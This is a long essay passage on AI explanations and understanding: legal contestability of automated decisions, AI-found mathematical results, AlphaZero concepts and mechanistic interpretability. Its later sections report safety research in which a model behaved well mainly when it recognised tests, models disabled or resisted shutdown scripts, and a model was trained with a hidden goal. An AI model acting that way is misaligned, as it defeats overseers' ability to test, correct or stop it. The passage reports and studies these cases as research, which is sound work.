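In the published examples from the law school network, the counterfactuals for both black students changed their race to white and raised their LSAT scores, while those for the white students changed only the scores. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that doesn't change race doesn't show that race made no difference. They also say that finding systematic bias requires statistics about many people, which explanations of single decisions don't provide.

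Ruling out discrimination in even one case could require checking many counterfactuals. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still have refused an applicant if she were white, or if she were a man, but not if she were a white man. Three yes-or-no traits give seven combinations of changes to check, and ten give 1,023.

Counterfactuals are also an unreliable way to find errors in someone's records. Suppose the bank's records are out of date and Lena really owes €4,000. Her true score is 30 − 2 × 4 = 22, so the bank should have approved her. If the bank tells her that an income of €36,000 would have been enough, she learns nothing about the mistake, but if it tells her that a debt of €5,000 would have been enough, she can see that something is wrong because she already owes less than that. Both statements are true of the model, and a bank that wants to avoid complaints has a reason to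 choose the first.

Huang and Grote conclude that it would be simpler to show people their records and ask whether the records are correct. The GDPR already gives people a right to access their data, and the Court of Justice treated that right as the way to check the data's accuracy. Wachter and colleagues worried in 2017 that someone might have to check tens of thousands of items without knowing which ones had mattered. The Court's judgment should make checking easier, because people must now be able to tell which data the company used.

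A refusal can also be wrong when the records are right. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that standard explanations can't show that such a refusal is wrong. Suppose a LIME explanation suggests that a model would have rated an applicant more highly if she had asked for a bigger loan. This seems absurd, and the model may well be wrong about some people like her, but its prediction that she won't repay could still be correct. Most models make some mistakes, so evidence of a mistake in a similar case isn't enough to reverse this decision.

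Freiesleben and colleagues look instead for evidence against the decision itself. This can be incorrect data, as in Lena's case, or relevant information that the model never considered, such as the drafts and notes of a student accused of cheating. They also propose checking whether models that are about equally accurate overall disagree about a particular person. This can happen because developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as which random numbers to start from.

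For example, a bank might train 100 such models and find that 70 refuse an applicant and 30 approve her. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random had at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. This is a good reason for someone to review her case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision, since the majority may be right. Huang and Grote separate the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to reverse a decision, and ask only for the first.

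The two papers also differ on what counts as a wrong decision. Freiesleben and colleagues judge a bank's decisions by its own aim of lending to people who will repay, and deliberately leave discrimination aside, whereas Huang and Grote include it. A counterfactual can therefore reveal one kind of wrong decision, one that depended on a forbidden feature, even though it can't show that the prediction was mistaken.

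The applicant doesn't need to know how the model works inside to do any of this, but she may need to know a lot about other things. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he weren't vegan. The model has learned that vegans often get too little iron. The man has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. To object, he has to know how diet, iron and fatigue are connected, which he couldn't learn from the counterfactual.

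Both papers recommend letting people test inputs of their own choice, but only a limited number, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. Huang and Grote would also provide case workers to help people decide what to test. A refused applicant could then do what the broker did with the bank's loan program, but with expert help and far fewer attempts. Huang and Grote admit that this would be expensive, and leave open how much expense is reasonable.

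### What people ask to know

These proposals rest on reasoning about what people need. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, recruited from a job agency and an apartment complex where mainly retirees lived, to find out directly. Each participant considered either an algorithm that predicts people's employment prospects or a health wristband for use in the care of older people, and had to decide whether to adopt it. Participants could ask whatever they liked, and a researcher answered.

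Participants asked about the data, the system's technical specifications, how people would use it, and its context. Those who saw high risks wanted to know the intentions behind its use, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it operated. Neither a counterfactual nor a formula can explain to a job seeker why the agency wants to predict her prospects.

The answers made participants more confident, but they had trouble finding the information they needed and judging how well they understood it. Some tried to rely on someone else to understand it for them. None of the participants had just been refused by the system, and someone who had might ask more about her own case.

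### Whether technical explanations meet the legal standard

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that technical explanations often create a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply with transparency rules but consumers learn little they can use. He thinks the right to an explanation should include a legal justification of the decision. Suppose a bank tells a woman that her age, 55, contributed 40% towards her refusal. She now knows what influenced the model, but not whether the bank was allowed to count her age against her. To justify the refusal, the bank would have to defend it under rules such as the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances.

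Górski seems right that people need a justification to contest a decision. But a company could write a respectable justification after the fact for a decision its model made on other grounds. The applicant therefore needs both a justification and a true account of what the model relied on.

Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that standard explanation methods alone don't satisfy the right to contest a decision. They say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to stronger evidence, including the chance to test other inputs, though the Court's ruling for CK didn't go that far. *An Uninterpretable Right* is more pessimistic, arguing that legal and machine reasoning are so different that rights to an explanation are reassuring but misleading.

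The Court's reasoning also makes it doubtful that a single counterfactual is enough, because the Court said that an explanation should help people contest decisions effectively. The statement about Lena's income is short, clear and true, and it shows her how a variation in her data would have led to a different result. But it wouldn't help her discover that the bank had her debt wrong. To help her contest the decision effectively, the bank would have to tell her at least which data it used and what values it had.

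### What Article 86 adds

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

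Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. If a hiring manager rejected April partly because of her rank, she could ask what part the ranking played. She couldn't learn that from a counterfactual about the ranking, because the manager might have rejected her at any rank.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a right to an explanation. The judgment in CK's case presumably means that Article 86 doesn't apply to solely automated decisions either. If so, it will mainly help people like April, in whose case a person made the final decision with the help of AI.

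Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement affecting the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. However, the right in Article 86 exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in that chapter, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a delay to those rules also delays the right.

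## Learning from AI results in mathematics and science

A refused loan applicant wants an explanation so that she can do something about the refusal. Scientists and mathematicians often want understanding for its own sake, or because it is the main thing their work is supposed to produce. When they use AI, they could come to understand the model itself or its subject, such as a disease. The bank's programmer, for example, understands her loan program but not its borrowers. Can someone do the reverse, and use a model she doesn't understand to learn why people get ill?

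### Learning about a disease from an opaque model

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that scientists can use a model to understand a phenomenon without fully understanding how the model works. In her view, the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

She starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which anyone can run with coins on a checkerboard. Schelling wanted to know whether individual preferences alone could segregate neighbourhoods, without institutional racism. He used two kinds of coin and moved a coin whenever more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board ended up segregated, even though he would have left any coin in place if just 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. This explains how segregation could happen. To explain why actual cities are segregated, researchers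 also needed evidence that people move for this reason, and they got only limited evidence many years later. Knowing the order in which the coins moved, or the programming language used to simulate them, would not have helped.

Sullivan thinks neural networks are similar, and compares some that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous, so they can use the network to understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, deep patient, predicts schizophrenia and many other illnesses from medical records, more accurately than competing models. But it did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little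 about a patient. If they are right, the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. Researchers can get hypotheses from it, but they would need clinical trials or long-term studies before using it to explain why anyone develops a disease.

Critics reply that this comparison shows only that evidence matters, which hardly anyone denies, and that opacity could matter as well. They also think Schelling's model is a poor analogy, because he chose its rule and could state it in a sentence, whereas the developers of a neural network don't know what rule it has learned. If they don't know which features the network uses, they will struggle to find evidence that those features have anything to do with the disease, so learning about the model is part of reducing link uncertainty. The critics accept that scientists can get correlations, ideas and perhaps some objectual understanding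 of a subject from an opaque network, but not much understanding of why things happen. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, compares machine learning models to phenomenological models, which describe how something behaves but not what makes it behave that way.

Sullivan and her critics both want scientists to know which features a model relies on, but they disagree about whether current methods can identify them. Sullivan wants scientists to have a general idea of how a model works and to use heat maps to check, for example, whether it tells dogs from wolves by the snow in the background. In later work, she writes that a model's inner details matter less than the higher-level features it relies on. The critics have reason to doubt current methods, because a heat map covers only one image and the network might use something else in the next. But even if researchers understood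 Deep Patient completely, they would still need evidence about patients to know whether patterns in hospital records reflect the causes of schizophrenia.

### A counterexample anyone can check

A computer-checked proof doesn't leave this kind of doubt about whether the result is true. But the proofs and counterexamples of 2026 show that mathematicians often verify AI results before they understand them, so doubt isn't the only obstacle to understanding.

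In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had used the AI model Claude Fable to find a counterexample. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* describes his announcement as a very casual social media post. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn each point into another point, where the coordinates can be complex numbers. Some of these maps are locally invertible, which means you can work out the input exactly if you know the output and roughly where the input was. According to the conjecture, you could always work out the input for these maps from the output alone.

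A quantity called the Jacobian determinant provides a test, because a polynomial map is locally invertible exactly when its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. The counterexample turns the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) into a point with these three coordinates:

$$\begin{aligned} &(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\ &y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ &2x-3x^2y-x^3z \end{aligned}$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map is locally invertible. But it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, for example, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Because three points share the same output, the map has no inverse, so the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. It is still open in two dimensions.

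Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the map with the proof checker Isabelle on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). But anyone who can do the algebra can know that the conjecture is false without understanding why such a map exists. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that the formula looks like "a massive miracle". The determinant could have contained about 1,300 terms besides the constant, all of which cancel. But each of the three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find a map like this.

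### What Tao's digestion adds

Other mathematicians soon explained the counterexample geometrically. Tao rewrote their explanation with as little advanced machinery and as few "miracles" as he could. The main idea is that the map is a disguised form of multiplication. It takes a linear polynomial and a quadratic one and multiplies them to get a cubic. For example, there are three ways to get the cubic with roots 1, 2 and 3:

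$$(t-1)(t^2-5t+6)=(t-2)(t^2-4t+3)=(t-3)(t^2-3t+2)$$

Three inputs therefore give the same output, which is why three points in the counterexample map to the same point. But multiplication is still locally invertible. Suppose you know that the linear factor was close to *t* − 1, and that the cubic has roots 1.01, 2 and 2.98. The linear factor must be *t* − 1.01, because the other roots are too far from 1. This works as long as the linear factor doesn't share a root with the quadratic. Tao ensures this by fixing the resultant, which is zero when the factors share a root, at a nonzero value. This also rules out trivial changes, such as doubling one factor and halving the other.

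The two factors have five coefficients between them, while the conjecture is about ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao therefore adds one more condition, on the coefficients of the cubic, which leaves a three-dimensional shape. He then shows that this shape is ordinary three-dimensional space in different coordinates. Of the three essentially different conditions he could have added, only one works. Tao writes that he doesn't have a completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this, although he can verify it by calculation.

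Someone who follows the digestion can say why three points collide, what would go wrong if the factors shared a root, and which choices in the construction mattered, although the digestion doesn't make the result any more certain. She might also ask whether multiplying polynomials of other degrees gives more counterexamples, a question the formula alone gives her no reason to consider. This fits Wilkenfeld's idea that a person who understands something can get a lot of useful information from a short description.

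It is also a good example of partial understanding. Tao replaced more than a thousand apparent coincidences with a construction in which one important step still seems surprising. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, takes another approach and explains which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but not the numbers in front of them. AI can also help people understand results as well as find them. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of his calculations.

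### A machine-checked refutation and its simpler proofs

Few people could check the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by hand. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes up to 2<sup>n</sup> attempts. According to the hypothesis, there is a fixed number *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2<sup>cn</sup>. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm for which the exponent grows roughly like

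$$\frac{n\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}$$

For large enough *n*, this is smaller than any fixed fraction of *n*, so the hypothesis is false. OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic then posted its own refutation, *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which also has a Lean proof. The website that hosts Anthropic's paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

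Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he hadn't verified the proof himself but it was safe to assume the exponential time hypothesis was false. By then, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted their own proofs, aiming for simplicity rather than the fastest possible algorithm. Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's to anyone who wanted to understand the result. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation. Lean had already confirmed the result, so the search for simpler proofs suggests that researchers wanted more than certainty.

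Understanding a result takes longer than checking it, and new results can arrive faster than people can understand them. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*, joked that the "endless buffet" of results was continuing while researchers still struggled to understand the earlier ones.

Even people who only want to use a verified theorem have to understand what it states. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that this statement is the one they meant to prove. Szeider checked this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the exponential time hypothesis.

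Szeider also calculated how large a problem has to be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything more efficient than trying every combination. The version that achieves the best bound needs at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Someone had to examine how the algorithm works to discover this. A programmer who had heard only that 3-SAT has a faster algorithm might wrongly expect faster software.

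### When a verified result is enough

Computer scientists had shown that many other problems are hard if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. They can learn that those results have lost their support without following the refutation. On 1 November 2026, a post on Computational Complexity (2026) discussed the hypothesis and two other well-known problems, explicitly assuming that the new proofs were correct. Mathematicians often cite results whose proofs they haven't studied, and did so long before AI. To use a theorem this way, they only need to understand what it says and when it applies.

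The Association for Human Mathematics opposes the influence of AI companies on mathematics. After OpenAI released over 700 files of mathematical work on 6 October, the group called in its *Statements* (2026) for mathematicians to stop working with the company and "return to a vision of science that centers human understanding". In November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced an AI-generated Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The group responded in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that AI companies value technical validity over clarity and understanding, and that no human could reasonably claim to understand the proof. Its *Members* page lists 808 people, 532 of whom have pledged not to use AI in their research.

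The group also objected that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty. This is one of its weaker points, because long human proofs don't meet that standard either, and a computer checks every step more thoroughly than a referee would. The group argued more persuasively that the Riemann hypothesis was valuable because it guided the development of large areas of mathematics, and that the AI proof doesn't advance understanding in the same way. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, similarly describes human understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems and proofs as its residue.

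But people can develop this understanding after they have the proof. They produced simpler explanations of the Jacobian counterexample and the Exponential Time Hypothesis result within days. It is less clear that they could do this for hundreds of results at once, or for a proof as difficult as one of the Riemann hypothesis would be.

### Reasons to understand when checking no longer needs it

In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding give four reasons why people might still want to understand results that AI can produce and check without them:

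- **Deciding what to pursue.** A community that is choosing an energy plan might start out wanting as much power as possible, then care more about preserving land once it understands the consequences. The forecasts were right all along, but people's priorities changed.
- **Acting effectively.** People who understand a result can apply it to new situations and notice faults.
- **Governing together.** Citizens need to know who benefits from a plan, who bears its risks and who is accountable for it.
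- **Understanding for its own sake.** Some people are simply curious.

These reasons support different kinds of understanding. The community has to understand what each energy plan would do, but not how the AI calculated its forecasts. Acting effectively becomes a weaker reason as AI gets better at finding faults and applying results. Deciding on goals and governing together give most people little reason to study a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so their main reason to understand it is curiosity. Mathematicians have a further reason if understanding it helps them decide what to work on next. Zhu, Lu and Ding similarly argue that people who understand a software system can come up with ideas for developing it even if its current version needs no correction.

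They also point out that understanding doesn't have to come before use. If an AI repairs an online service and the repair passes its checks, the company can deploy it immediately while an engineer reconstructs the fault in a separate environment. But anyone making a decision that depends on understanding the fault has to learn about it first.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People who want to understand what an AI has discovered may not be able to. Tao had a formula to explain, but there is no written account of the ideas behind AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays better than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero's neural network that were new to humans and teach them to top players, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

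They treated a concept as a pattern in the network's internal activity. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores possible continuations and prefers some to others. The researchers compared the activity along a continuation it preferred with the activity along worse ones, and looked for the simplest pattern that was stronger at every step of the preferred one. Then they discarded most of what they found:

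1. They kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
2. They removed another 27.1% of the remainder because these concepts weren't consistently easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from games between humans.

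Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated three or four concepts each. Next, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but without names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they tried new positions based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
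|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average. That seems too small, because these changes imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. Even with that larger error, the gain is probably more than luck, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

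The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions, so the players may have learned to expect strange moves in general rather than any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it is less likely with players this strong because they already look for unusual ideas. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

One position illustrates what the players might have learned. A grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a natural developing square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then moved it to the same square. Because of that weakness, White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The grandmaster found none of the four moves based on this concept beforehand, and two of four afterwards.

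Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the positions for this concept have in common. The players may therefore have learned to find some of AlphaZero's moves without being able to state the principle behind them, like the people who could predict a classifier's output but couldn't describe its rule. They could then play better chess without being able to explain the concept in a textbook.

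The experiment supports part of Sullivan's argument, since the grandmasters could learn about chess without knowing anything about AlphaZero's network. Link uncertainty was also low, because AlphaZero plays the same game they do and its ideas are known to work. But someone had to look inside the network to find the concepts and choose the positions.

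## How far researchers can reverse-engineer a neural network

The researchers who searched AlphaZero for chess ideas wanted only a few patterns from its network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to work out how a whole network turns its inputs into outputs. They have a better chance of fully understanding a system than any other kind of user, because they can read every weight, record all the activity and change any part of it. Much of their work is finding circuits, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as sets of components, and the connections between them, that jointly produce some behaviour.

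It isn't obvious what these researchers would have to know to finish reverse-engineering a network, or whether their methods could reveal it. One way to find out is to try similar methods on a machine that people already understand.

### A chip whose design is known

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used standard methods from neuroscience to study the MOS 6502, the processor in early computers such as the Apple I. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors, accurately enough to simulate it running old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviour.

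The researchers knew what a satisfying answer would look like, because electrical engineering students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers. The part that adds consists of simpler circuits, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. At each level, a student can explain how the outputs depend on the inputs. She can therefore understand the mechanism fully without knowing every detail, such as what a particular transistor does while *Donkey Kong* loads.

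| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", such as ones that store a value | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that one game needed and the other two didn't | None of them is specific to a game |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | A few transistors whose activity closely tracked brightness | The examples had no direct role in setting the brightness |
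| Averaging the activity in each region | Rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predicting one region's activity from another's | The registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results | The accumulator also affects the registers |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip processes information |

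Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time by jamming them in the "on" state, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 186 stopped only one. Those 186 do simple jobs such as helping to add numbers, which a different game might also need, although the test makes them look specific to *Donkey Kong* or *Pitfall*. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out a similar gap in neural network research, where experiments have shown that a component matters to a behaviour without showing what it contributes.

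Jonas and Kording had every connection in the chip and the state of every transistor, and several of their findings were true, but they couldn't get the chip's hierarchy from the data. Nothing in a recording marks a group of transistors as an adder, so people have to think to look for one. Jonas and Kording say it would have helped to know in advance that the chip had adders, or to control exactly what code it ran. For example, if the chip had done the same sum at every step, disabling transistors would have revealed much more about how it adds.

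The experiment tested what Jonas and Kording call a naive use of existing methods, on ten simulated seconds of each game, so it doesn't prove that nobody could figure out how the chip works from this sort of data. Neural network researchers have an advantage because they can choose any input. But a small team of engineers designed the chip in separate parts with clear functions, whereas nobody plans the parts of a trained neural network, so there may be no equally tidy hierarchy to find.

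### The recipe and the weights

A trained network may not have any description that is both short enough to grasp and accurate enough to work. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) suggests a demanding test: the description should let people program a powerful network directly, without training it.

A tic-tac-toe player who follows three rules will never lose, even though there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody knows an equivalent set of rules for Go, although people have long tried to distil the game into books. Someone who has learned any small number of rules for Go could still improve a lot by learning the rest.

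Lillicrap and Kording think this is because much of what a capable network learns comes from a complicated world. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. These facts don't follow from any short principle, so a system with as much knowledge as people have must store many of them. Researchers had compressed networks that classify photographs, but couldn't readily get them below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people couldn't understand the compressed versions either.

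The instructions for making a network are much shorter than a list of its trained weights. They specify the architecture (how the units connect), the objective (the score that training is meant to improve) and the learning rule (how training adjusts the weights). Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students understand this code and can adapt it to new problems, but someone with only the trained weights could do little with them beyond the original task.

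This is a good account of what people need to know to build networks, but it is less useful for finding out what a particular network has learned. Depending on the training photographs, the same recipe could produce a classifier that recognises wolves by their faces or one that recognises them by the snow behind them. A better theory of training might help. Interpretability researchers have mostly described the mechanisms they find in trained networks, so *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) proposes using such a theory to explain how and why those mechanisms form.

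Lillicrap and Kording's argument is also about whole networks. Even if no short description covers everything a network does, some of its parts could have short descriptions.

### Rebuilding part of a network by hand

The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) reported that his team at OpenAI understood about 3,000 of them quite well. But he also wrote that "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network", and challenged other researchers to fully understand one.

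Some of the neurons researchers understand best respond to curves at particular angles. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how the network detects curves. Its early layers respond to simple edges, later layers combine these into lines and slight curves, and the curve neurons combine the lines and slight curves. To test this explanation, the researchers wrote a small program that set the weights of an artificial version, covering hundreds of neurons over five layers. When shown synthetic curves in a range of sizes and angles, the artificial neurons responded approximately as the originals did.

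This is about as close as anyone has come to understanding part of a working network by rebuilding it. Jonas and Kording mention a similar standard for brains, under which people understand a region once they can replace it with a synthetic part. This standard also fits the philosophical accounts that treat understanding as an ability, and designing is the most demanding of the six abilities Speith and colleagues describe.

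The hand-built version didn't handle colours and textures as well as the original. The researchers had understood the main idea of the circuit, but not everything that makes it work on real photographs.

The circuit was also unusually easy to simplify. Its ten curve neurons share nearly the same design, rotated to different angles, and many of the neurons that feed into them repeat in the same way. This repetition left researchers with the equivalent of about 1,000 weights to understand, instead of around 50,000. Large language models have billions of weights, and it is unclear whether repetition would simplify them as much.

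Researchers have got much less far by the stricter standard of accounting for everything a network does. In *AlgZoo* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. This is consistent with the work on curves, since building something that behaves roughly like the original network is presumably easier than fully understanding it. ARC thinks that fully understanding a network with a few hundred parameters probably has to become fairly easy before anyone can fully understand a large language model.

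### The case for understanding everything

How much researchers need to understand depends on their purpose. One important purpose is to find dangerous flaws in language models, such as a tendency to deceive people or to pursue a goal the developers didn't intend. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether they should aim for full understanding to find them.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues that researchers should try to reverse-engineer neural networks. A model that reliably does what its developers want and a model that behaves well only to pass their tests could look the same from outside. The post compares studying such a model from its outputs to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which shows what the program is doing, often discovers at once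 that several of her assumptions were wrong. The post also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working, which matters because future models may differ a lot from current ones.

Circuits have become much simpler. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500. More recently, researchers have explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

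To do this, though, the researchers trained new models in which most weights are zero, instead of explaining an existing model. The circuits may also be misleading. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match what the models compute. If so, the circuits have the same weakness as the broker's formula for the bank's loan program.

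*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead splits a network's weights into components. Researchers can run any combination of these components in the original architecture, so they can assume less about the form of the network's computation. They hope that people can understand small parts separately and eventually combine the explanations to understand the whole network.

Even *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* admits that fully understanding neural networks might be impossible. It offers no watertight definition of full understanding and says that all existing techniques score zero on the strictest tests of it. One reader went further in a comment, addressing the aim of enabling a person to answer any question about a model given enough time. The reader argued that to be certain of even one answer, the person would have to know that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates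 it, which would mean taking in far more detail than a human can. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly doubts that anyone can explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp.

These are strong objections to seeking certainty. Researchers who favor the ambitious approach could reply that they would settle for answers much more reliable than today's. The commenter anticipated this reply and said it would then be unclear how their approach differs from the pragmatic one.

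### The case for partial understanding

The best-known statement of the pragmatic approach is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The company's interpretability team had been trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, but was disappointed by its own and others' progress. The team now starts from a safety problem, picks a task that would show progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, had told Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want.

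The team's main example is a safety test of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour, which goes against the developers' intentions, had dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in them. Researchers at Anthropic compared the network's internal activity on a single pair of prompts to find a pattern associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted this pattern, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

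They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model. Subtracting the pattern may have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doubts this happened, but says researchers should check for it.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside the network. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was trying to follow two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority, it always complied. However, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown even with a clearer prompt.

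The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was another reason it changed course. Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activity as a combination of a few recurring patterns, which researchers hope will correspond to concepts people recognise. The team spent much of 2024 on them and found ways to reproduce the activity more accurately, but couldn't say how much accuracy was enough. Fidelity scores for ordinary explanations have the same problem. When the team tried the autoencoders on practical tasks, such as building classifiers that would keep working on unfamiliar data, the results were mostly disappointing. The autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

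Critics worry about what a focus on tasks will leave out. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. The paper's team replied that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but that too many already do. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if people judge interpretability by whether it beats simpler methods, the work that survives will be whatever wins that comparison, whether or not it helps anyone understand a model.

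That objection is convincing only if understanding has a use that the tasks don't measure, and ruling out rare flaws may be one. Google DeepMind's team thinks that networks have some prominent structure that people can understand, plus a long tail of messier rules that also affect performance, and it is willing to leave the tail unexplained. This seems reasonable for explaining what a model does often. But if a model misbehaves only in response to a rare phrase, the cause could easily be in the tail.

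### Searching for a planted goal

Researchers can measure how far partial understanding goes by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether people can find it. In a 2025 experiment that Google DeepMind describes, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it.

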